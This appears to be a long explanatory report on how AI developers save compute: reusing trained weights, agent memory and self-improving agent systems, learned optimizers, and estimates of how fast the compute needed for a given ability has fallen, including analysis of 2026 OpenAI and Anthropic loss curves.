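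Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) later found in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* that searches with shared weights clearly beat random search on some large, realistic image tasks, though the advantage depended on the task. Because shared weights have to suit many designs, a good design may score badly if the weights suit other designs better.

### Several generations on one base

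Leading developers now reuse weights mainly by giving one base model several rounds of post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. The two models had nearly equal pre-training losses, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

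The same pattern seems to hold over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) concludes from the losses Pachocki published that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. The figures may be somewhat misleading, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this time and measured the losses on a small set of code.

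Equal losses don't prove that two models share weights, because a developer might train a new base that is cheaper to run but no better at prediction. OpenAI doesn't publish which of its models share a base. AI Futures' best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that most of them are modifications of one another and only a few, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, are new bases.

Post-training also takes a lot of compute. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, the company used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as before, and o3 uses more compute for each answer. OpenAI has not published the absolute amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute it saved by not training a better base model.

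Ivanov made a broader estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If this applies to other developers, a company that never improved its base model's text prediction could still advance about half as fast as one that did. It's uncertain whether post-training could keep up that pace for many generations on the same base.

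### What old weights lose and pass on

Weights that have trained for a long time can become less able to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Ossification is one form of it, and the lower final skill of OpenAI Five may be another. Agarwal and colleagues saw a more severe case when they trained an agent to make a simulated human body run. After 10 million steps it had nearly stopped improving, and when they continued past 15 million, it got worse. Moving its knowledge into a new network avoided the decline. The new network learned faster than the same design trained from scratch for the first 10 million steps, and then both reached about the same level. In this case, reuse saved 10 to 12 hours on one chip.

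Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier, because it changes the same weights that hold that knowledge. If the new data don't require an ability, training on them won't correct the model when it loses that ability. A common remedy is to mix in some of the old data, which adds to the compute. If a fifth of the tokens are old, a developer who wants to train on 100 billion new tokens has to train on 125 billion in total.

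Reuse also passes on flaws. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a new agent may take over biases and other unwanted traits from the old one. They also found that two old agents with similar scores produced new agents of different quality, so an agent's score does not fully predict how good its successor will be. When many models share a base, a flaw in that base can appear in all of them, and each developer may have to find and correct it separately.

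### When a fresh start is cheaper

Whether reuse saves compute depends on how the developer counts the compute for the original model. If that model already exists, its compute is spent either way, and only the additional training matters. A developer who is still deciding whether to train a base has to include it, divided among all its uses. Reuse is then cheaper if

B ÷ n + a < F

where B is the compute for the base, n is the number of uses, a is the compute to adapt it for one use, and F is the compute for an equally good model from scratch.

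The results of Komatsuzaki and colleagues give approximate values for upcycling. If training the dense language model took 100 units of compute, converting it and training it further took about 50, and training an equally good mixture-of-experts model from scratch would take between 100 and 120. Conversion therefore saves at least half if the dense model already exists. If the developer trains the dense model only to convert it, the total is 150 units, which is more than training from scratch. If the dense model has two uses, each takes 100 units (half of the original training plus 50 for conversion), and reuse breaks even or saves a little. The second use can be releasing the dense model itself.

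The same rule explains why distillation saves compute for a company that already runs a large model for its customers, but not for someone who needs one small model and has no teacher. It also means that two honest reports of the same project can differ widely. A team that downloads a free base will report only a, although the result also required the compute for B.

F also changes over time. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to train from scratch, while an old base keeps the loss it had when its training ended. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, so a two-year-old base was about 0.04 behind a new one. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, so a base now falls about 0.04 behind in three to four months.

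## Reusing lessons, code and search methods across tasks

Lessons written in words or code are easier to reuse than trained weights, because almost any language model can read them. An agent can keep advice about its tasks, pieces of working code, or better ways to search for improvements. Adding a lesson takes little compute because the agent's weights don't change. But the agent uses tokens to write, find and read its lessons, and advice from one task may be wrong for the next.

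### How an agent stores a lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory for agents that work through a stream of tasks. For each task, the system goes through five steps:

1. It converts the description of the task into a list of numbers that represents its content, and looks for the most similar earlier task.
2. It adds the lessons from that earlier task to the agent's instructions, and the agent attempts the new one.
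3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. A language model writes a few short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and some advice. A success yields a strategy to repeat, and a failure yields a mistake to avoid.
5. The lessons join the store, together with the task description and the record.

In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. An agent without memory looked only at recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. An agent with a relevant lesson opened the full order history and found the right date.

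A store can also hold code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saved programs that worked and reused them in later tasks. This saves the tokens needed to write the same program again, but the program has to suit the new situation.

### What memory costs and saves

Ouyang and colleagues tested their system on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on websites. They compared it with two older kinds of memory: Synapse, which shows records of earlier attempts to the agent, and AWM, which extracts routines from successful attempts. The last column of the table shows tokens per task divided by the success rate.

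| Memory (agent uses Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 50,800 | 125,500 |
| Synapse | 42.1% | 58,500 | 139,000 |
| AWM | 44.1% | 59,400 | 134,600 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53,100 | 108,700 |

All three memories raised the success rate, but only ReasoningBank lowered the cost per success, by 13%. Its lessons saved about 1,500 tokens per task by reducing the number of steps the agent took, but judging the attempts and writing the lessons added about 3,700. ReasoningBank also raised the success rates of two stronger models, by 7.2 and 4.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

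The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. On the shopping tasks, it was right about 73% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. Lessons from failures also helped. The agent solved 46.5% of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with both kinds.

The agent solved 49.7% of the shopping tasks with lessons from one earlier task but only 44.4% with lessons from four, compared with 39.0% without memory. The right amount probably depends on the question, and *EvolveMem* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has a language model adjust it. The model reads a log of wrong answers and changes how the system searches its memory, for example how many entries it retrieves or whether it matches exact words. If the score drops too far, the system goes back to the best earlier settings. On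 questions about long conversations, seven rounds raised the score, which measures how well answers match the correct ones, from 30.5 to 54.3. The new settings also helped on a second set of questions. These are tests of recall, though, and the method needs questions with known answers to learn from.

### A longer memory in every prompt

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a whole playbook instead of a few matching lessons. (This is a different Zhang and Hu from those who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The playbook consists of short entries, which can be strategies, common mistakes or usable code. After each attempt, one call to a language model extracts lessons and another turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-copies. Each entry also has counters for how often it helped or misled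 the agent.

Adding entries one by one avoids a problem the team saw when a language model rewrote the entire memory at every step. At one step, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent solved 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step, the model shortened the memory to 122 tokens and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any memory.

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate applications such as email, the playbook raised the average success rate from 42.4% to 59.4%. The rate still reached 57.2% when the system learned only from the results of running its code, without access to correct answers. GEPA, the method that rewrites prompts, reached 46.4%.

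Building a playbook in a single pass over 90 training tasks took about 40 million tokens, compared with 206 million for GEPA. But the agent then read about 366,000 tokens per task with the playbook, compared with 172,000 without it. That is 2.1 times as many tokens for at most 1.4 times the success rate, so each solved task took at least about 50% more tokens.

The difference in price may be smaller, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of the playbook agent's input came from the cache, which cut its input bill by 83%. But an agent without a playbook also repeats much of its prompt and would get a discount too, so the 83% saving doesn't show that the playbook pays for itself.

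A playbook might still lower the cost of each gain in a search with expensive tests. Suppose the hypothetical developer, who pays $1 per proposal and $9 per test, uses a playbook that raises the price of a proposal to $2.13 and the number of successes per hundred proposals from 4 to 5.6. A search of 100 proposals then costs $1,113 instead of $1,000, but each 1% gain costs about $199 instead of $250. It is uncertain whether a playbook would help that much with proposing changes to AI systems, since AppWorld tests everyday tasks.

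### The break-even rule

Some reusable knowledge takes a lot of compute to produce before it saves any. If F is this upfront cost, it pays off after

F ÷ (old cost per improvement − new cost per improvement)

improvements. A developer who spends $10,000 to lower the cost of an improvement from $250 to $150 needs 100 improvements to break even. If the knowledge becomes outdated after 60, the developer has saved $6,000 and lost $4,000 overall. The new cost has to include everything that reuse adds each time, such as longer prompts. If it isn't lower than the old cost, the investment never pays off, however small F is.

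The cost of using an improved prompt can quickly exceed the cost of finding it. *From Frontier to Frugal*, by Akbar, Qu and colleagues at Amazon, used GEPA to improve a small model's prompt for mathematics problems in ten languages. The search cost four cents and raised the success rate of the model, Claude Haiku 3, from 67% to an average of about 75% over three runs. But the prompt grew from 13 words to 467. The extra words cost about $0.00015 per question, so after about 270 questions they had cost as much as the search. Even so, each additional correct answer costs only about a fifth of a cent.

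### Agents that learn how to improve agents

A lesson about one website is useful only on similar sites, but knowledge of how to improve an agent might help with any task. The Darwin Gödel Machine already let agents rewrite their own code, but people had written the step that reads the test results and decides what to change. It also relied on the fact that an agent that gets better at programming tasks is probably better at rewriting itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at reviewing papers.

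*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing papers. The meta-agent reads earlier versions of the program and their results, and may rewrite any part of it, including the meta-agent's own code. The language models, the tests and the rule for choosing parent versions stay fixed. The meta-agent started with only tools for running commands and editing files, and a short instruction to modify any part of the code.

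They ran the search for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, and repeated it five times. In the first task, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the second, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking, but in the final test it had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median results on new tasks.

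| Method | Papers, % correct | Robot, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71 | 0.372 |
| Meta-agent can't change | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier agents | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 71% overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and guessing in the right format would score about 50%. The lead over the version people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant. In the robot task, the agents found something useful, since most of their reward functions made the robot jump, while a reward for height alone made it stand still. On programming tasks, where the older system already worked, hyperagents performed about as well as that system.

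Without being told to, the meta-agents wrote code to track scores across rounds and save conclusions for later. One noted that version 55 of its paper reviewer was accurate but rejected too many good papers, that version 64 was more balanced, and that a later change had made the reviewer far too lenient. It then planned to combine the strengths of versions 55 and 64. Another added a check for reviewers that nearly always gave the same answer. One reviewer had accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which rose to 63% after the correction. Some meta-agents also planned large changes early in a search and small, safe ones near the end.

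### Does the search method work on a new task?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues moved the agents to a task they had never seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They first had to choose which agent to take from each earlier search. They looked for agents whose descendants had improved quickly, using the average over all descendants of

(descendant's score − agent's own score) × 0.6^g

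where g is the number of generations between them. A child that scores 10 points higher counts as 6 points, and a grandchild that does so counts as 3.6.

They then ran 50 rounds on the new task, keeping the meta-agent fixed. Moving the two parts of the program separately let them see which one helped.

| Taken from the earlier search | Gain in each of five runs, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|
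| Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 1, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0, 0, 10, 19, 56 | 10 |
| Meta-agent only | 55, 57, 62, 63, 66 | 62 |
| Both | 54, 60, 63, 63, 63 | 63 |

Every run with an experienced meta-agent did far better than every run that started from nothing, which is good evidence that the meta-agents had learned something general. Agents from the hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task. Iacob and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Red Queen Gödel Machine, where nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coding agents and the reviewers shared.

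The meta-agents may have learned something fairly simple, however. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format. The meta-agents came from a search in which the paper reviewer had the same problem, so some of the gain may come from knowing how to find and fix it. A better test would start from a grader that already works. Zhang and colleagues tried this with an existing grader and an experienced meta-agent. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full set of problems. They didn't run the same test with an inexperienced meta-agent, so it's unclear how much the earlier experience contributed.

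The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer searches. When the meta-agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with experience reached 64% and those without reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Earlier experience therefore seems to save rounds at the beginning without leading to a much better result.

The token counts allow a rough test of the break-even rule. An earlier search of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens, 33 million for rewriting and 51 million for tests. On the grading task, one round takes about 0.33 million tokens for rewriting and up to 0.11 million for testing, so 50 rounds with an experienced meta-agent take about 22 million. How many rounds an inexperienced one needs for the same result is uncertain:

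| Rounds needed without experience | Tokens | Tokens saved by experience | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88 million | 66 million | 2 |
| 100 | 44 million | 22 million | 4 |
| 50 | 22 million | 0 | never |

These figures are rough because weak agents don't get a full test and later agents may use more tokens per round than early ones. The earlier search also produced a paper reviewer, so a developer who wanted one anyway would get the experienced meta-agent without using extra compute.

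Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In every run, the agents soon adopted a well-known kind of rule that favors high scores but gives a bonus to agents with few children. With these rules, the average score over both tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule that people had written. Each method was run five times, and none of the differences was significant.

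### Starting from earlier programs

An evolutionary search for programs can also start with programs from earlier searches. TurboEvolve, by Yang and colleagues, keeps several partly separate populations, as AlphaEvolve does. To start each population from a different kind of solution, it groups similar programs and gives each population one group. It then replaces some of the weaker programs in a group, up to 30% of the group, with strong ones from other groups, but always keeps the best 10%.

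They tested this on the Fourier problem, using programs from earlier searches on the same problem. When the pool kept its best programs, how the system distributed them made little difference. After they removed the top 20%, the grouped start led to better final results than a random one. So distribution matters mainly when none of the programs is very good yet.

Every search in that test received the same pool, so the results don't show how much compute a warm start saves over starting from nothing, or whether programs for one problem help with another. The saving should be large when a developer returns to an old problem, since the search doesn't have to find the same programs again. But a pool can hold a search back if all its programs share an approach that can't be improved much further.

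### Learned optimizers

The most compute-intensive attempt to learn a reusable method was a learned optimizer, built before these agents. Adam and Muon update a model's weights using fixed formulas that people designed, while a learned optimizer uses a small neural network. This network receives the gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, and outputs the weight changes. Researchers train it by using it to train many other models and adjusting it so that those models' losses fall faster.

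In 2022, Metz and colleagues at Google introduced VeLO, trained in this way on a large variety of tasks. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month of work by one of Google's AI chips). Without any tuning, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on about half of a set of 83 small tasks.

A method that takes a very large amount of compute to develop must be used heavily before it saves compute overall. If VeLO made training four times faster, a run that took four TPU-months would take one, and VeLO would break even after about 1,300 such runs. With one-hour runs, it would need nearly four million. The largest runs would recover the compute soonest, but VeLO worked poorly on models with more than about 500 million parameters, runs longer than about 200,000 steps, and reinforcement learning, all of which were unlike the tasks it had trained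 on.

Independent tests were less favorable. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues ran VeLO on a standard set of larger tasks. They found that one of its settings needed tuning for each problem, and that VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than competing optimizers.

Later work has tried to reduce the upfront compute. Thérien and colleagues (2024) applied the μP rules, which let learning rates tuned on narrow models work on wide ones, to learned optimizers. Their optimizer took about 100 chip-hours to train and matched or beat VeLO in their tests on wide networks. F is then tens of thousands of times smaller than it was for VeLO, so even a modest saving could be enough to recover it. But developers of large models still mostly use hand-designed optimizers, such as AdamW and Muon.

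### When old lessons do harm

Knowledge from one task can make results on another worse, which researchers call negative transfer. This happened several times in the tests of agent memory. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AWM routines lowered the success rate on WebArena from 41.7% to 40.8% and raised the average number of steps from 8.0 to 8.9. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the same method lowered the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 30.1% when the agent moved to new subject areas. A routine that closely fits one site may lead the agent to look for buttons that another site doesn't have.

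The evidence that memory helps across websites is limited. On the 29 WebArena tasks that involve several sites, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 13.8%, or from three solved tasks to four.

Reusing lessons can also hurt performance when the lessons are wrong. In the ACE experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested agents that labeled items in financial reports while learning from their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the agents had correct answers to learn from, but fell to 67.3% when they didn't, because they had no reliable way to tell good lessons from bad ones. A noisy test could have a similar effect in a search for AI improvements, since one unlucky result may lead an agent to write down a rule against a good idea.

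The benefit also depends on the model. On the standard AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% without a playbook and GPT-5.1 averaged 54.2%. Playbooks that each model wrote for itself raised DeepSeek's score by 17 points and GPT-5.1's by 6. Much of what the lessons contain may already be built into stronger models. Akbar and colleagues found that the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 93% of the mathematics problems with a plain prompt and 94.2% with an improved one. If its prompt grows as much as the older model's did, each additional correct answer takes more than six times as many extra tokens as it did for the older model.

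Lessons can also lose some of their value when they are moved from one model to another. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports this loss when a weaker model uses lessons written with a strong one. Its method, which also evolves the instructions for writing lessons, reduced the loss by 4 to 7% compared with earlier methods and needed 4.8 times fewer trial runs than ACE.

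Stored results become outdated when the test changes. In a control experiment, Iacob and colleagues brought in a new evaluator but kept the scores from the old one. The ranking of agents barely changed because the old scores were still guiding the search. ReasoningBank only adds lessons, which is safe on a fixed set of websites, but an agent that works for years would also need to find and remove lessons that no longer hold. Checking the lessons takes more tests, and a developer who updates the model every few months may have to repeat those tests each time.

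## How fast the compute needed for a fixed ability has fallen

If better search and reuse save compute, later developers should need less of it to reach the same ability, and in language modelling they do. By the best-known estimate, the training compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Several newer estimates of the rate of decline are much higher, mostly because they measure something else.

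### Estimating efficiency from old models

Two models from different years usually differ in size, training data and method. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model but used 100 times the compute, the comparison alone doesn't show how much the better methods contributed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics to separate the two. They gathered test results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, on three standard collections of text. For 231 of the models, they also had the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

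loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the number of years since a reference date, and the other letters are constants. The first term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the second is the loss from limited data. Without the two factors that contain t, this is an ordinary scaling law, except that it has no constant term for irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate one. The two factors shrink both terms a little each year even if N and D stay the same, and this yearly shrinkage is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

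The next step is to convert the shrinkage into compute. Let T_N be the time in which better methods have the same effect as doubling the model's size, and T_D the time in which they have the same effect as doubling its data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

1 ÷ T_C = 1 ÷ T_N + 1 ÷ T_D

By the median estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. A T_N of 14 months and a T_D of 21 months, for example, would give that halving time, though these two values are invented. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If computer hardware followed the usual rule of doubling every two years, it improved much more slowly.

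This covers only progress in pre-training. It excludes post-training and anything that helps a finished model give better answers, such as letting it reason step by step. Ho and colleagues found that growing compute contributed more to the fall in loss than better methods did.

The main weakness of the method is that newer models also tend to be bigger, which makes it hard with any formula to separate the effect of time from the effect of size. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill has argued that correcting for the overlap between time and size might reduce this gain about tenfold, to 2,200-fold. Over eleven years, that would change the rate only moderately, from the compute needed halving every nine months to halving every twelve.

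The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation. Versions that let the exponents differ or change over time, so that methods might help more at larger scales, explained 88 to 91%. These results are too similar to give much evidence for one possibility over the other.

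### Most of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Newer activation functions and better ways of representing the order of tokens helped a little. The modern optimizer and normalisation layers helped most, but each saved less than half the compute.

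The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate savings would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. When the team tested all the changes together, it measured a 7.9-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about two thirds of the predicted gain, so a developer who combines the gains from separate tests may overestimate the total by half on that scale.

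Some innovations were hard to test in this way, so the team looked for estimates in other studies. Mixture-of-experts models might double efficiency, better ways of dividing text into tokens might raise it 1.7-fold, and better data might raise it at most threefold. The team considered the last two estimates too uncertain to include in its totals. Even with a generous allowance for everything it hadn't tested, the team could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models. That is at most 1.5-fold a year, or a halving of the compute needed every 20 months.

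To see where the rest might come from, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, tuning the learning rate for each design. In this experiment, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Most other changes did not show this pattern. A Transformer with parts typical of 2017 improved with scale at the same rate as a modern one, so the newer parts save about the same share of compute at every size tested.

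The second innovation that matters more at large scale is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Under the earlier rule, developers put most of any additional compute into larger models. The 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers had worked out the earlier rule on small models, where the two rules give similar results, but it wastes more and more compute as training runs grow.

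For the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in compounding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and curves fitted to models of that size can diverge widely when extended to large ones. The 352 could easily be wrong by a large factor. It's also uncertain which rule developers followed when choosing model size. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger, because the advantage grew within the range the team measured, and a study of speech models had found the same.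 The total of 3,360 still leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

### How the rate changes with the scale

Suppose a new design replaces an old one within a five-year period, and nothing else changes. With 10¹⁸ operations of training compute, the new design is ten times as efficient, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured rate of progress over the five years then depends on the size of the training run:

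| Operations for the old design | Advantage of the new design | Average gain per year | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10-fold | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| 10²⁰ | 40-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| 10²² | 160-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

All three rates are correct and describe the same invention. A researcher who tests small models would report slow progress, and one who compares the largest models would report progress more than twice as fast.

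Measured progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If budgets in the example keep growing that fast after the five years, the new design's advantage over the old one rises by about 53% a year even though nobody has invented anything, while progress measured against the new design is zero. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the apparent steady flow of new ideas may come from growing compute budgets, which let developers benefit more from a few old ideas.

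Estimates for image recognition fit this pattern. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. A later study fitted a scaling law to many image models and found a halving time of nine months. The studies differ in other ways too, but scale-dependent gains should be smallest for a fairly low and old target like AlexNet.

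### Why newer estimates are higher

Newer estimates range from about tenfold to 60-fold a year:

| What falls | Factor per year | Halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8 months |
| Compute for a given ability, counting the whole stack of methods | about 10 | 4 months |
| Price of reaching a given benchmark score | about 13 | 3 months |
| Training compute to catch up with an earlier model | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

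The tenfold figure is an Epoch AI estimate from February 2026. It should be higher than the estimate for pre-training alone because it covers every kind of method. A model that learns to reason in post-training can reach a benchmark score that once required a much larger base model, even if its pre-training is no more efficient than before.

The highest estimates come from comparing the first model to reach some level of ability with later models that reached it using less training compute. These estimates help predict how soon smaller companies can match today's leaders, but they don't reliably show how fast the leaders' own methods improve. The first developer to reach a new level doesn't know the way that uses the least compute, while later ones can learn from its published results, train on text its model wrote, and concentrate on the same tests.

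The results also depend heavily on which model comes first. If that model used more compute than it needed, the next one looks like a large advance. In one such analysis, the gains for separate levels of ability ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and including xAI's Grok 4 produced rates above a billion-fold. Because the rates vary so much, their average of 60-fold a year is weak evidence that training methods improve that fast.

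Distillation complicates catch-up estimates, which usually count the student's training compute but not the teacher's. In the earlier example, the student took 300 units of compute excluding the teacher's and 3,940 including it. A 13-fold gain in a table of catch-up models could therefore come entirely from what the researchers counted.

Better training data causes a similar problem. If a developer filters web text more carefully and reaches the same loss with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled by the usual definition, even if the training program is unchanged. But if an older model wrote or filtered the text, its compute should be counted too. Data that resemble the test can also raise a benchmark score without making the model better at anything else.

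Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, from September 2026, is for the fall in the price of using models. The fall on a single test can differ greatly from this average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

The price of using a model can fall without any reduction in training compute. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes the same training compute as one with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion. If the two models are about equally good, the smaller one does the same work with a fifth of the compute per token. Cheaper chips, better software for running models, shorter answers and lower profit margins reduce the price further. All of these savings help a developer who tests AI agents, because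 each test means running a model, but most of them are irrelevant to one who tests changes to pre-training.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and since then leading developers have kept most details of their training secret. This changed somewhat in November 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. All the losses were measured on the same set of code, which came from OpenAI's own software and wasn't in the training data.

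METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, which the fit placed in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so a fall of 0.022 raises the typical p by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

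The second line covers only about nine months, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how the trend is fitted. The change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which thezvi points to, may have distorted the first slope, but it came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break two years later.

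Another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that recent models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that their losses on the three were strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that code alone explains the break, though OpenAI's models could differ from open-weight ones.

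Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear. OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had been falling all along. The two companies used different test data, so comparing the curves' shapes is more informative than comparing their values.

Both curves combine the effects of better methods and bigger training runs, and it's hard to convert loss into compute. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 and the scaling law from the first section holds with κ = 0.05. A fall of 0.022 is then equivalent to using 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 to using about 30 times as much. With κ = 0.1, the figures are 1.2 and 5.5. If the developer also used four times as many chips for the second model, better methods would account for a factor of 7.5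 in the larger fall with κ = 0.05, and 1.4 with κ = 0.1. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

### No matching break in ability

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, which both aim to summarise ability in one number, shows a break in trend at the time when the base models may have suddenly started improving faster. One might expect such a speed-up to appear in the finished models too.

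Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, offer a hypothesis to explain this, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. Benchmark scores depend on both the base model and how well the model uses many tokens to work towards an answer, so scores can rise while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. From 2023 to 2025, scores may have risen mainly because models learned to reason at length, and in 2026 more of the progress may have come from better base models. Scores could then rise steadily overall even though one source of the gains accelerated.

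It fits Ivanov's finding that open-weight models kept getting better at a fixed loss. Techkoll also reports Kaplan's point that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved ability, including on the Epoch index, while loss hardly changed. The compute needed for a fixed loss can therefore fall at quite a different rate from that needed for a fixed benchmark score, and the break in 2026 is evidence only about the rate for loss.

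### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One possible cause is that AI systems have started to speed up the research. thezvi quotes a METR employee who says much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not just from having more of it. But the timing is only weak evidence for this cause. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests that most of this effect was still to come when loss began to fall faster.

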